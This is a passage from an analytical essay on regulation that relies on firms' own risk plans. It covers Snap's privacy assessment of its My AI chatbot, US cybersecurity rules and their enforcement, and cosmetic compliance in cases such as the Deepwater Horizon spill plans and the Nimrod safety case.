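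Article 36 requires the company to consult the authority before it starts if the assessment shows that a high risk would remain. Guidance from Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains that this means the risk left after the company's own safeguards. The authority has eight weeks to respond and can take six more in complex cases. But under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 36 GDPR Prior consultation*, it must give the company written advice only if it thinks the processing would break the law. The GDPR's preamble, which Alston & Bird reproduce, allows an authority to prohibit the processing later even if it did not respond in time. A company might therefore disclose its most awkward plans, wait two months and get no assurance.

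### Snap's assessment of My AI

Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, launched a chatbot called My AI for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023. It used new technology from OpenAI, and people were likely to tell it about their health and other private matters. In its first seven weeks, about 35 percent of its daily British users were aged 13 to 17. Snap carried out an impact assessment and later rewrote it several times.

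To assess a risk, a company grades how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, then combines the two into an overall grade. It lists its safeguards and grades the risk again. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) gives these grades from the fifth version of Snap's assessment:

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Overall | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers see unsuitable content, including adverts | Probable | Significant | High | Medium |
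| Teenagers do not understand how My AI uses their data | Probable | Significant | High | Low |
| Users share sensitive data, which could leak | Probable | Significant | Medium | Medium |
| Teenagers are harmed by profiling | Remote | Significant | Medium | Low |

Snap's two main safeguards against unsuitable content were to pass the user's age group to OpenAI's model, with instructions to respond suitably, and to let parents see whether their child was using My AI. Snap judged that these and other measures reduced the risk from high to medium. If it had still rated the risk as high, it would have had to consult the ICO.

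No instrument can check these grades, unlike the temperature limits in a hamburger plant's plan. Snap graded the combination of "probable" and "significant" as high overall in two rows and medium in a third. The difference may be justified, because "probable" in the third row describes people sharing sensitive data, not necessarily coming to harm. But such small distinctions can determine whether a regulator hears about a product.

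The first four versions, written between February and May 2023, were much less detailed and gave one-word grades without explaining them. They also recorded that the risk to teenagers was still high after safeguards, and that Snap "accepted" it. On the face of it, Snap had to consult the ICO before launch, and it did not.

In March, Snap asked the ICO for a meeting that would cover My AI. The meeting took place on 20 April, the day after Snap released the chatbot to all its British users. When the ICO informally asked for the assessment, Snap declined, calling it a "live document". The ICO obtained it only after issuing a formal notice in May.

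In October 2023 the ICO provisionally concluded that Snap had broken Articles 35 and 36. It proposed to stop Snap processing British users' data for My AI until the company had a compliant assessment. Snap replied that the "high" grade was a mistake. In a signed statement, a senior executive said that the grade agreed in meetings before the launch was "medium", and that nobody noticed the error as the team copied it from one version to the next. The ICO observed that this had happened four times in a process Snap described as "careful, thorough and rigorous", but accepted the explanation. Snap submitted the fifth version in November, and in May 2024 the ICO closed the case without a penalty.

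The ICO closed the case after Snap rewrote its assessment. It examined whether Snap had considered the risks and explained its reasoning, but declined to endorse Snap's conclusions, including that people would, if anything, be more cautious with My AI than with older online services. The ICO also made no final finding on whether the assessment was adequate at launch, although Article 35 requires an assessment before processing starts and My AI had been running for almost nine months when Snap produced the fifth version.

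Snap also changed the product. Its early assessments had relied on a notice telling new users not to share sensitive information, but in May 2023 it moved that instruction to a support page. It introduced a revised notice in December, and by February 2024 parents could turn My AI off on a teenager's account. Malcolm Dowden of Pinsent Masons, a law firm, warned against dismissing the outcome as "nothing to see here", because Snap had won by engaging with the ICO's concerns. In its announcement, *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO warned companies to deal with the risks of generative AI before launch. Snap's experience probably weakened that warning, because the company had launched first, kept the product running and paid no fine.

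### How often companies consult the regulator

Consultation is rare in most countries. *The requests for prior consultation* (Osiej and Czarnecki, 2020) surveyed European authorities on how many requests they had received. Finland reported 90, Croatia 35, Sweden 30, Britain 10, Latvia and Iceland 5 each, and Germany 1. Austria's authority, the DSB, received one request in 2023, one in 2024 and none in 2025. It answered 2,498 written requests for legal information in 2025, so people were evidently willing to contact it about other things.

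The totals are not fully comparable. The Polish authority told Osiej and Czarnecki that some letters headed "request for prior consultation" were ordinary legal questions, and other countries may have counted such letters. Osiej and Czarnecki also report that Polish managers feared attracting a fine. Countries with fewer fines showed some sign of having more consultations, but Osiej and Czarnecki acknowledged that they had too little data to establish a cause.

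Low numbers could mean that companies' safeguards work, that companies skip the assessment, or that they choose the grade that lets them avoid the regulator. Behn and colleagues could use later loan defaults to show that German banks had understated their risks. Privacy harms seldom leave such a clear record, so nobody can check companies' "medium" grades in the same way.

### Fines and reprimands

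Authorities can fine an organisation up to €10 million or 2 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a missing or inadequate assessment. Actual fines are usually much smaller. In 2019 the Swedish authority fined a municipality 200,000 kronor, less than €20,000, after a school used facial recognition to take attendance for 22 pupils. The school had not carried out an adequate assessment or consulted the authority, and it had no valid legal basis for using the data. The Dutch authority fined International Card Services €150,000 for introducing online identity checks for about 1.5 million customers without an assessment. In 2024 the Greek authority fined the migration ministry €175,000, partly for incomplete assessments of surveillance systems at reception centres. Ireland's €405 million fine against Instagram in 2022 covered several breaches, including a failure to carry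 out an assessment.

Authorities depend heavily on outsiders to bring them cases, and outsiders report what they can see. Of the about 1,800 tips the DSB screened in 2025, 666 concerned video recording. A passer-by can spot a camera over a doorway but is unlikely to notice a wrong grade in a company's assessment.

British enforcement has been particularly light. In 2024 the ICO reprimanded a school in Essex that had introduced facial recognition for canteen payments without first assessing it. Erdos (2025), in *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024-25*, notes that a reprimand has no direct legal effect. He found that the ICO carried out 43 investigations under the UK GDPR that year, down from 285 the year before, and issued no enforcement notices under it. The number of investigations is a crude measure of a regulator's work, since it may get results informally. But a duty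 to keep evidence is much weaker if nobody is likely to ask for it.

Judges have sometimes been stricter about the content of assessments. In the Snap case, the ICO relied on a 2019 High Court judgment about police facial recognition in South Wales, under which an organisation must exercise "reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry and consideration". The High Court found the police force's assessment adequate. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2020 because the force had wrongly assumed that its cameras did not infringe people's right to privacy, and so had not properly assessed the risks.

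### Waldman's criticism and the evidence on quality

Most companies keep their assessments confidential, so researchers cannot easily grade a representative sample. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 45 studies of how privacy assessments work in practice. Only four were quantitative, and many of the interview studies had weak methods, so nobody can say with much confidence what proportion of assessments are good.

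In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) and *Industry Unbound* (2021), the American law professor Ari Waldman argues that vague duties in privacy law lead companies to produce visible signs of compliance, such as policies, training, privacy officers and impact assessments. He argues that regulators and courts then come to treat those signs as compliance itself. Sociologists of law had already described this process in other fields. Waldman's interviews at technology companies suggested that privacy staff often had little influence over product design. He also describes vendors selling software to automate much of the paperwork.

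Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan had reached a more favourable view in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They interviewed leading privacy officers in five countries and found that, in the United States and Germany, many had real influence over business decisions. The two studies probably disagree partly because they interviewed different people. Privacy officers may overestimate their own influence, while the engineers Waldman interviewed may not know about bad ideas that privacy officers stopped earlier. Margot Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri (2021) also see value in impact assessments, but want companies to disclose more of them.

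An assessment can lead to changes in a product when its author wants to find problems. In 2018 the Dutch government commissioned and published an assessment of Microsoft Office, which identified eight high risks, largely from data the software sent back to Microsoft about its users. By mid-2019 Microsoft had changed the software and its contract terms enough for the government to consider those risks resolved. As a large customer, the government could threaten to buy other software, which most people using a chatbot cannot do.

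The Snap case partly supports Waldman, because a better-reasoned document was enough to satisfy the ICO. But the ICO provisionally rejected the first four versions, which should have been enough if regulators simply accepted symbols.

### Published assessments under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 makes it harder for the largest online platforms to keep their reasoning private. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they pose to society every year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must pay for an independent yearly audit, send the reports to the European Commission and publish them, though they may remove confidential parts. In April 2024 TikTok launched a scheme in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first assessing its risks. The Commission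 threatened to suspend the scheme, TikTok withdrew it within days, and in August TikTok made a binding commitment not to bring it back. In July 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Temu, an online marketplace, had assessed its risks inadequately because it relied on general industry information instead of evidence about its own listings. The Commission's test shoppers had found baby toys and small electronics on Temu that broke EU rules. The Commission examined Temu's assessment more closely than the ICO examined Snap's conclusions, but it supervises only a few dozen services this way, while data protection authorities are responsible for millions of organisations.

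### The simplification proposals

In May 2025 the Commission proposed exempting organisations with fewer than 750 employees from keeping Article 30 records, unless their processing was likely to pose a high risk. A medium-sized company would then assess its own risk to decide whether it had to keep even this basic record.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed wider changes in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package includes a unified approach to impact assessments, according to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR*. EU-wide lists would replace the national lists of processing that does or does not need an assessment, and companies would get a common template. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), it supports a single list of high-risk processing and common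 templates. Under the Council's position, companies would have to report a data breach to the authority only if the breach was likely to pose a high risk to people, and they would have 96 hours to do so, up from 72. Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

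A single list would spare companies from comparing the rules of 27 countries, and a template could make assessments easier to compare. The case for cutting record-keeping duties is weaker. Ponce Del Castillo (2026) argues in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* that removing these duties can make violations harder for individuals to prove, and leave authorities and courts to reconstruct facts that companies once had to record. Her objection is especially strong where officials see nothing in advance, because a record made at the time may be the best evidence of what a company did.

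The single list would more often determine whether a company has to write an assessment. But the company would still rate the risk that remains after its safeguards, and so decide whether it has to consult the authority.

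## Plans examined after a breach: legally required cybersecurity programmes

A company's poor privacy assessment can go unnoticed for years because the people it harms often don't know about it. American firms also keep most of their cybersecurity plans private, but the law usually requires them to report a serious breach, and the regulator can then ask for the plan.

Cybersecurity plans must also account for an adversary, unlike plans for hazards such as corrosion in a refinery. A criminal will look for the one weakly protected mailbox in a firm, and will change methods when a defence becomes common. A plan can therefore become inadequate even if nothing inside the firm has changed.

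### Three versions of the duty

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the Security Rule in 2003 under HIPAA, the main American law on health records. It applies to hospitals, doctors, health insurers and "business associates", such as billing companies that handle patient data. Each must accurately and thoroughly assess the risks to its electronic patient data, then reduce them to a "reasonable and appropriate" level. An organisation can decline an "addressable" safeguard, such as encryption, if it is unreasonable in its circumstances, but it must record why and adopt an equivalent measure if that would be reasonable.

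The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the Safeguards Rule, which covers financial firms that banking regulators don't oversee, such as mortgage brokers and car dealers that arrange loans. The original rule required firms to identify foreseeable risks to customer information, design safeguards against them and test whether the safeguards worked (FTC, 2021). The current rule requires a written risk assessment with criteria for grading risks (eCFR, *§ 314.4 Elements*). A "Qualified Individual" must run the programme and report to the board in writing at least once a year.

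New York's rule, known as Part 500, took effect in March 2017. It applies to banks, insurers and other firms with a licence from the state's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), which will also house the office overseeing New York's frontier AI law. The current duties come largely from NYDFS's *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023). A firm must update its risk assessment at least annually and base its security programme on it. Each April it must also file one of two documents:

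- a certification that it materially complied with the rule during the previous year, based on records that can demonstrate this; or
- an acknowledgment that it did not, listing every section it failed to meet and giving a timetable for repairs or confirming that they are complete.

The firm's top executive and its chief information security officer must both sign, much as two executives certify a listed company's accounts.

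| | Security Rule | Safeguards Rule | Part 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | "Accurate and thorough" | Written, with grading criteria | Updated at least annually |
| Second proof of identity at login | Not named | Required, with a written exception | Required, with a written exception |
| Regular filing with the regulator | None | None | Certification or acknowledgment |
| Time allowed to report a breach | 60 days if it affects 500 people or more, under a companion rule | 30 days if it involves 500 consumers or more | 72 hours |

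All three require firms to put safeguards in place as well as write them down. None requires a regulator to accept the plan before the firm handles anyone's data.

### The health regulator's audits

The best evidence on the quality of these plans comes from a check that did not wait for breaches. In 2016 and 2017 the HHS Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the Security Rule, selected organisations at random and gave them ten business days to send in documents. Its auditors graded each duty from 1, for full compliance, to 5, for no evidence of a serious attempt. HHS Office for Civil Rights' *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020) gives these results for healthcare providers and insurers:

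| Grade | Risk analysis | Acting on the risks | Posting a privacy notice online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 9 | 4 | 75 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 | 4 |
| 4 | 21 | 28 | 6 |
| 5 | 13 | 16 | 15 |
| Not applicable | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 63 | 63 | 103 |

None of the 63 earned the top grade for risk analysis, and business associates did about as badly. Only 16 of the 104 organisations in the two groups scored better than a 3, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018).

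Some organisations sent irrelevant documents, including a description of a patient's prescription coverage and a form on which employees accepted a code of conduct. Others sent template manuals with no sign that anyone had adapted them. Some believed that buying a security product satisfied the whole rule. A few had identified a risk and planned to encrypt the data but had never done so.

The auditors graded documents remotely, so an organisation with sound security and poor records would have failed. Of the 56 organisations that responded to the draft findings on risk analysis, 20 said they had misunderstood either the law or the request. Many of the audited providers were practitioners' offices, so the results are weaker evidence about large hospitals. Still, an organisation that sends a leaflet on prescriptions when asked for its risk analysis probably doesn't have a risk analysis.

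The much better results for privacy notices suggest that organisations are more likely to meet a duty when it is specific and anyone can see whether they have met it. But posting a notice is also far easier than analysing risks, which could explain much of the gap. The open-ended duty to analyse risks did work for at least one small provider, whose analysis improved from inadequate in 2010 to comprehensive in 2015.

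### The enforcement drive

In 2024 the Office for Civil Rights began its Risk Analysis Initiative, a series of cases on this duty. HHS (2026) announced the eleventh, against a treatment centre, in February 2026. The fourteenth followed on 18 June, against the employee health plan of the retailer Spencer Gifts. HHS also described that case as the office's twentieth action over ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The plan had reported an attack on servers holding its members' data, and investigators found that it had not carried out an accurate and thorough risk analysis. It paid $450,000, according to Troutman Pepper Locke.

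A settlement often puts the firm's next plan under closer review. MMG, a business associate, must send HHS a new risk analysis and get its revised policies approved, according to JD Supra's *HIPAA Business Associate Settles with HHS OCR Following Alleged PHI Breach*. British offshore operators need similar acceptance before they start work, but MMG's requirement came with a settlement more than five years after its December 2020 incident.

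Sidley's *Risk Analysis in the Crosshairs* (2026) reports that four recent ransomware settlements all included a failed risk analysis. The settlements show that these firms broke the rule, but they are weak evidence that following it would have kept the attackers out. In the random audits, 88 of 104 organisations failed on risk analysis. At that rate, the chance that four organisations picked at random would all fail is about 51 percent. The office also selects cases partly because the analysis looks bad.

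They also give other firms only a modest incentive to comply. A hypothetical clinic might have a 1 in 50 chance of a reportable breach each year and, after a breach, a 1 in 10 chance of a $450,000 settlement. If it neglected its analysis, it would risk an average of $900 a year in penalties, much less than a thorough study would cost. An attack could cost the clinic far more in lost business, which is a better reason to plan. But patients bear much of the harm when their records leak, and the clinic has less reason to spend money preventing that harm.

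### Certifications that proved false

New York's annual certification gives the regulator a signed statement to compare with what it later finds, and for several firms the two have not matched.

An employee of Residential Mortgage Services, a mortgage bank, approved a login to her email account although she knew it wasn't hers. The company blocked the intruder but did nothing more, then certified that it had complied throughout 2019, according to Crowell & Moring's *Recent Cyber Incidents Likely to Expose Lacking Substance in Risk Assessments*. It had never carried out a comprehensive risk assessment. It also hadn't reported the incident, and NYDFS discovered the failures during a routine examination (Jones Day, 2021). The company paid $1.5 million in March 2021. The case shows that regulators who send examiners need not rely entirely on firms to report their own breaches.

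The next month, National Securities, which held a New York insurance licence, agreed to pay $3 million. According to Clifford Chance (2021), it had suffered four incidents between 2018 and 2020 and told NYDFS about only two. It had also certified that it complied for 2018, although its email had neither a second identity check nor an equivalent safeguard. Alston & Bird describe the order against it as the first announced order to fault a firm specifically for a false certification.

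Healthplex, an insurance agent and adjuster, paid $2 million in August 2025 to settle with NYDFS. After moving its email to a new system in 2021, it had not required a second proof of identity for web access. An intruder got into a mailbox of more than 100,000 emails containing sensitive information about tens of thousands of people, according to Steptoe. NYDFS faulted the company's certifications for 2018 through 2021, and the settlement required an independent audit of its login controls, according to Pillsbury. An analysis on Mondaq criticizes the order for arguably expanding the rule's requirements, including the duty to dispose of old data. If so, an executive could sign a certification in good faith and learn years later that the regulator read the rule differently.

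Until the 2023 amendment, the annual form allowed firms only to certify full compliance. BakerHostetler's *Are You Ready for It?* explains that firms can now certify "material" compliance or admit that they fell short. An executive who knows of a serious gap can therefore file honestly, and NYDFS gets a dated list of unfinished repairs. But if an intruder later exploits a gap that a firm admitted, the admission is evidence against the firm, so some firms will be tempted to call their gaps immaterial.

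Reporting a breach carries a similar risk. Order Express, a firm small enough to be exempt from many of Part 500's requirements, notified NYDFS of a security incident. That notice led to an investigation and a $250,000 fine over its inadequate risk assessment, according to Data Protection Report (2026). But National Securities received a much larger penalty, partly for incidents it did not report, which gives firms some reason to report anyway.

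### From open-ended duties to named controls

All three regulators have moved towards telling firms which precautions to take. The most prominent is multi-factor authentication, which requires at least two kinds of proof at login, such as a password and a code from a device. This helps because criminals can steal or guess a password fairly easily.

The FTC amended the Safeguards Rule in 2021 by a vote of three to two. The rule still starts with the firm's own risk assessment, but it now names controls that the firm must normally adopt:

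- multi-factor authentication for anyone who uses any of its information systems;
- encryption of customer information, both in storage and in transit;
- an annual attempt to break into its own systems, plus a search for known weaknesses every six months, unless it monitors its systems continuously;
- disposal of customer information within two years of its last use, unless the firm still has a legitimate need for it.

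The Qualified Individual can approve an alternative to the encryption requirement if encryption is infeasible, and to the login requirement if another control is at least as secure. This makes the rule less rigid than one requiring a particular valve, and it makes an identifiable person responsible for the exception.

New York's rule required some specific controls from the start, including multi-factor authentication for anyone connecting to a firm's internal network from outside, unless the security chief approved an equivalent. For other access, the firm could choose "effective controls" based on its risk assessment. The 2023 amendment extended the multi-factor requirement to anyone accessing any of the firm's systems, with a narrower version for small firms. It also deleted the words "based on its risk assessment" from the duty to encrypt, so a firm can no longer use its own assessment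 to decide that encryption is unnecessary. The last of these changes took effect in November 2025, according to ComplianceForge, a compliance vendor.

HHS proposed similar changes to the Security Rule in January 2025, after large breaches rose substantially between 2018 and 2023 (Bourque 2026, *HIPAA Security Rule Amendments Now Projected for July 2027*). The proposal would require multi-factor authentication, encryption, an inventory of equipment and an annual compliance audit. It drew nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*.

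HHS had planned to issue the final rule in May 2026. In July it moved the rule to its list of "long-term actions" and gave July 2027 as the projected date, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) caution that such dates are only projections. In late 2026, health organisations still work under the older, more open-ended duties. Under the proposal, they would have 240 days to comply once HHS published a final rule.

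### Whether the plan needs a prescriptive floor

Coglianese and Lazer's reasons for leaving the plan to the firm apply poorly to a dentist's office securing its email. The dentist knows little about how criminals steal passwords, and thousands of other offices use the same software. Officials who see breach reports from all of them are better able than the dentist to identify a few precautions that nearly everyone needs. Minimum requirements like these are also easier to check, because an examiner can find out whether a login requires a second proof of identity without judging the quality of a long risk assessment.

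Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson, the two commissioners who voted against the FTC's 2021 amendments, made a reasonable case for keeping the open-ended rule. While the FTC was still considering the changes, they argued that it had no basis for concluding that the existing rule was inadequate or that the firms it covered had worse security than others. They expected the new requirements to add significant costs without materially reducing risk. In their dissent, which JD Supra quotes, they warned of a "check-the-box compliance exercise" that would take money away from addressing each firm's particular risks. For example, a small firm's only security specialist, working part-time, might spend a month documenting encryption while an unusual but more dangerous weakness went unfixed.

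Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, and Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter voted for the amendments. In *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan*, Khan and Slaughter (2021) called the overhaul "sorely needed" because information security had become much more complex in the twenty years since the original rule. According to another summary on JD Supra, they also said that firms would keep their flexibility. The written exceptions support this claim, at least for login controls and encryption. But neither side had good evidence on whether requiring named controls would reduce breaches.

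The New York cases offer evidence both for and against naming specific controls in a rule. National Securities lacked multi-factor authentication even though the rule named it. But NYDFS could easily prove this failure, whereas it would have been harder to prove that the firm had not chosen "effective controls". Residential Mortgage Services had multi-factor authentication, but an employee let the intruder through, so the firm still needed a plan for training staff and investigating what the intruder had seen.

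The strongest reason to keep the list of minimum requirements short is probably that attackers adapt. New York's original definition of multi-factor authentication gave a text message to a mobile phone as an example of a second proof of identity. Criminals learned to intercept those messages, often by persuading a phone company to transfer the victim's number, and the 2023 amendment deleted the example. Under the old wording, a firm could have met the rule with a control that was becoming easier to defeat. HHS's proposal has already taken nearly two years, so a long list of technical requirements could be out of date before it took effect.

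The evidence therefore seems to support requiring a few widely useful controls, with written exceptions and a continuing duty to assess other risks, more than it supports either an open-ended plan or a detailed rulebook. That evidence is mostly that the plans were poor and that named controls are easy to check. New York's full login requirement has applied only since November 2025, so it is too early to tell how much it has reduced breaches.

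## How required plans turn into paperwork

The unadapted template manuals that some healthcare organisations sent to federal auditors had probably done little to change how those organisations protected patients' records. This is cosmetic compliance, in which a firm produces the documents the law requires but doesn't change its practice.

Cosmetic compliance differs from fraud, in which a firm knows that what it writes is false. Peanut Corporation of America, for example, sent customers certificates for batches it had not tested. Cosmetic compliance also differs from honest error. The people who left a warehouse explosion out of the Toulouse factory's hazard studies shared the view of most specialists at the time. A third separate problem is failure to carry out a sound procedure, as when workers at Boeing closed a door plug without the record that should have triggered an inspection.

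These categories overlap in practice. A template manual becomes part of a fraud if a manager certifies that the company follows it while knowing that it doesn't. But cosmetic compliance doesn't require bad faith, because people who write empty plans often believe in them.

### Why courts and auditors accept the documents

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which banned discrimination but barely specified what employers had to do to comply. Employers created visible structures, such as grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies, and personnel managers and lawyers spread them from firm to firm. Once most large employers had these structures, they came to look like compliance. Defence lawyers cited them in court, and judges began to infer fair treatment from their existence without asking whether they worked,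 so employers had in effect helped to write the standard that courts applied to them.

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested this account on 1,024 federal discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges deferred to these structures more over time, and were most likely to defer when plaintiffs had little clout and when the case depended on something about the employer that nobody could observe directly. Most safety plans also concern something nobody can observe directly, such as how close a refinery is to an explosion. Ari Waldman's criticism of privacy assessments applies the same theory to another field.

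The law can also reward a firm for having such structures. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), Kimberly Krawiec argues that American law reduces penalties for firms with "effective" compliance programmes, although courts are poor at recognising them. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, a convicted company with the standard starting score pays between one and two times a base fine. An effective programme cuts this to between 0.4 and 0.8 times. On a base fine of $10 million, the range falls from $10–20 million to $4–8 million, so a company would save money with a $1 million programme that changed nothing, if the court judged it effective.

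The guidelines also state that failing to prevent the crime does not by itself make a programme ineffective. That is fair, because no programme prevents every crime, but it weakens the most obvious evidence that a programme is bad.

According to Krawiec, a firm might want an ineffective programme because breaking the law may be profitable when penalties are low or detection is unlikely. Or managers may gain from the misconduct, for example through bonuses, while shareholders bear most of the losses. The penalty discount for having a programme also affects honest firms, which have to buy the same training and manuals to avoid looking negligent.

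Krawiec acknowledges that in many cases judges have not been persuaded by a company's policies and training. There are exceptions. In 2003 a federal appeals court spared a hospital punitive damages for discrimination because it had an anti-discrimination policy, a grievance policy and diversity training. Courts also rarely grant the sentencing discount, and the US Sentencing Commission counted only 11 cases in about thirty years. Large companies get most of the benefit of a compliance program earlier, when prosecutors decide whether to charge them and on what terms to settle.

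Auditors have a more practical reason to rely on documents. They cannot watch every weld or read every loan file, as Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, points out in *The Audit Society* (1997). Instead, they check that the firm has a system for controlling welds or loans and that the system leaves records. Firms learn to produce those records. A firm can therefore become easier to audit without becoming safer, and a clean audit reassures people who will never see the welds. BP's audits before the Texas City explosion had this weakness.

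A shortage of expertise pushes regulators the same way. Carrigan, Febrizio and Shapiro (2020), in *Regulating Agencies*, compare safety planning with the economic analyses that American agencies must write for new rules. They note that checking a specific calculation usually takes more expertise than checking the process that produced it. An agency short of engineers will naturally prefer to check the process.

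A firm that expects its plan to be checked may also start writing it for the checker. *Artefacts of risk management*, in *Risk&Regulation*, examines when staff become distracted by the "forensic" role of documents such as risk registers, meaning their use as evidence of who knew what. Suppose a site manager wants to list a corroded pipe but has no money to replace it. The entry would help the next engineer, but a prosecutor could also use it to show that the manager knew about the pipe. If the manager leaves it out to avoid that risk, the register becomes less useful to the plant.

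### Why people inside the firm go along

Some plans are empty because nobody knows how to do what they describe. Lee Clarke, an American sociologist, called these "fantasy documents" in *Mission Improbable* (1999). His examples include plans for surviving a nuclear war and for cleaning up a huge oil spill. Planners had little or no experience of such events, so they borrowed from smaller or loosely similar ones and treated the problem as a larger version of those. The resulting plan could persuade the public that somebody was in control, even though it could not guide a response. Clarke did not think the planners were necessarily lying. An organisation required to plan for something unmanageable will still write a plan, and its staff may come to believe it.

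Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair found a different problem in Australian coal mining, where managers had decades of experience with the hazards. Their 2009 article on trust and management-based regulation described companies whose head offices had sophisticated safety systems that worked much better at some mines than at others. Where people at a mine distrusted head office, or miners distrusted their managers, they tended to see a new system as another demand from outsiders or a way of shifting blame, so they filled in the forms and carried on as before. This evidence comes largely from interviews in one industry, so it shows how a head office plan can become ineffective at the mine better than it shows how often that happens.

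A safety document can also make work more dangerous, because people might have hesitated to start without it. *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2022) calls a document that lets work start an "enabling device". Suppose a builder may not dig a trench until it has given its client a risk assessment. The supervisor takes the assessment from the last job, changes the address and sends it in. The client files it and lets the digging start, though nobody has looked at the soil.

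Hutchinson and colleagues describe four ways in which such a document drifts away from the danger, and the trench can illustrate all of them:

- It becomes speculative. The supervisor guesses that the soil is firm.
- It makes the guess look more real, because "soil: firm" is now in a signed form.
- It satisfies the wish to have dealt with the problem, so nobody orders supports for the trench walls.
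- People start to manage the document instead of the hazard. After heavy rain, the supervisor updates the form and the digging continues.

The article is theoretical and does not measure how common this is. Its claim is also narrower than the title may suggest. A document that makes someone test the soil is still useful, but a form is dangerous when it removes a reason to stop work and doesn't prompt anyone to check for hazards.

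### Walruses in the Gulf of Mexico

Before Deepwater Horizon, companies drilling in the Gulf of Mexico needed a government-approved plan for responding to an oil spill. In June 2010, while BP's well was still leaking, a House subcommittee compared BP's plan with those of Chevron, ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil and Shell. The five plans were nearly identical, and the same contractor had prepared them all. Four of the five, including BP's, mentioned walruses, which live in the Arctic. BP's 2009 plan also listed a wildlife expert who had died in 2005. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, told the subcommittee that the walruses were an embarrassment.

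Plans can be similar and still be good. The five companies worked in the same sea and relied on many of the same clean-up firms, so writing each plan from scratch would have been wasteful. The stray paragraph about walruses mattered as evidence that nobody at four of the companies or at the Minerals Management Service, which approved the plans, had read them with much care, though it would not have made the spill any worse.

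The more serious fault was in the numbers. According to *Deep Water*, BP had claimed that its contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day. Its plan included a worst case of 250,000 barrels a day, about four times the well's peak flow. On paper, BP was ready for a much larger spill than the one that happened. But skimmers, the vessels that collect oil from the surface, recovered only about 3 percent of the roughly 4.9 million barrels that escaped. That averages about 1,700 barrels a day over the 87 days the well flowed, or less than half a percent of the claimed capacity.

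Part of the gap came from how federal rules measured skimming capacity. A company could rate a skimmer by multiplying its pump's hourly capacity by 24 hours and then by 20 percent to allow for bad weather and other losses. A pump that could move 1,000 barrels an hour therefore counted as 4,800 barrels a day. The formula did not account for how much oil the skimmer could find, although oil on open water quickly spreads into a thin, broken film. A company could follow the rules and still report a capacity far above what any fleet had achieved.

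Clarke's theory fits these figures well, because crews had rarely recovered more than a small share of any large spill at sea. The idea of an enabling device also fits, since BP needed an approved plan to drill. But the Gulf case suggests a limit to Clarke's theory. After the disaster, oil companies built and stored equipment for capping a leaking well on the seabed, and regulators required operators to show that they could use it. Planners could have done better before the spill, but they would have had to start by admitting that skimmers would not collect most of the oil, a fact the approved plans hid.

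### The safety case for an aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably reached a very hot duct in a bay beside the fuselage. The Ministry of Defence had recently paid for a safety case that should have found this danger.

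Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated for the government and published the Nimrod Review in October 2009. He found that everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about thirty years. They saw the safety case as a way to document that it was safe. The engineers had little reason to look hard for a design fault, and they missed this one.

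A long safe record is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a particular kind of fire. Under a standard statistical rule, the 95 percent upper confidence limit for the true rate is about three divided by the hours flown, so the record is still consistent with one fire every 100,000 hours. The rule also assumes that conditions have not changed, but the Nimrod had acquired its air-to-air refuelling system years after entering service, the aircraft were ageing, and a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod in November 2004.

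BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the safety case between 2001 and 2005. At a meeting in 2004 it presented the work as complete, although its engineers had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and about 30 percent "unclassified". The Review found that BAE had deliberately kept those figures from its customer. QinetiQ, a defence company acting as independent adviser, approved the work without checking it properly. The Ministry's project team, which managed the aircraft, had given the job to an official with too little experience and supervision.

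The Nimrod case therefore spans several categories. It began as something closer to honest error, because people sincerely believed the aircraft was safe. Treating the analysis as a formality made the compliance cosmetic, and hiding the unfinished work was deceptive. Leveson's worry about confirmation bias is also relevant.

This example is weaker evidence against having regulators accept safety cases. The Ministry commissioned the document, managed the aircraft and needed it to fly, so nobody with real authority had the job of objecting. HSE's offshore assessors did have that job. Carrigan and colleagues argue more generally that management-based regulation works best when the regulator can evaluate the plans.

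Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", so that writers would start by looking for danger. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written in-house. The in-house requirement would have ruled out much of what the oil companies filed in the Gulf.

### Planning laws that changed what plants did

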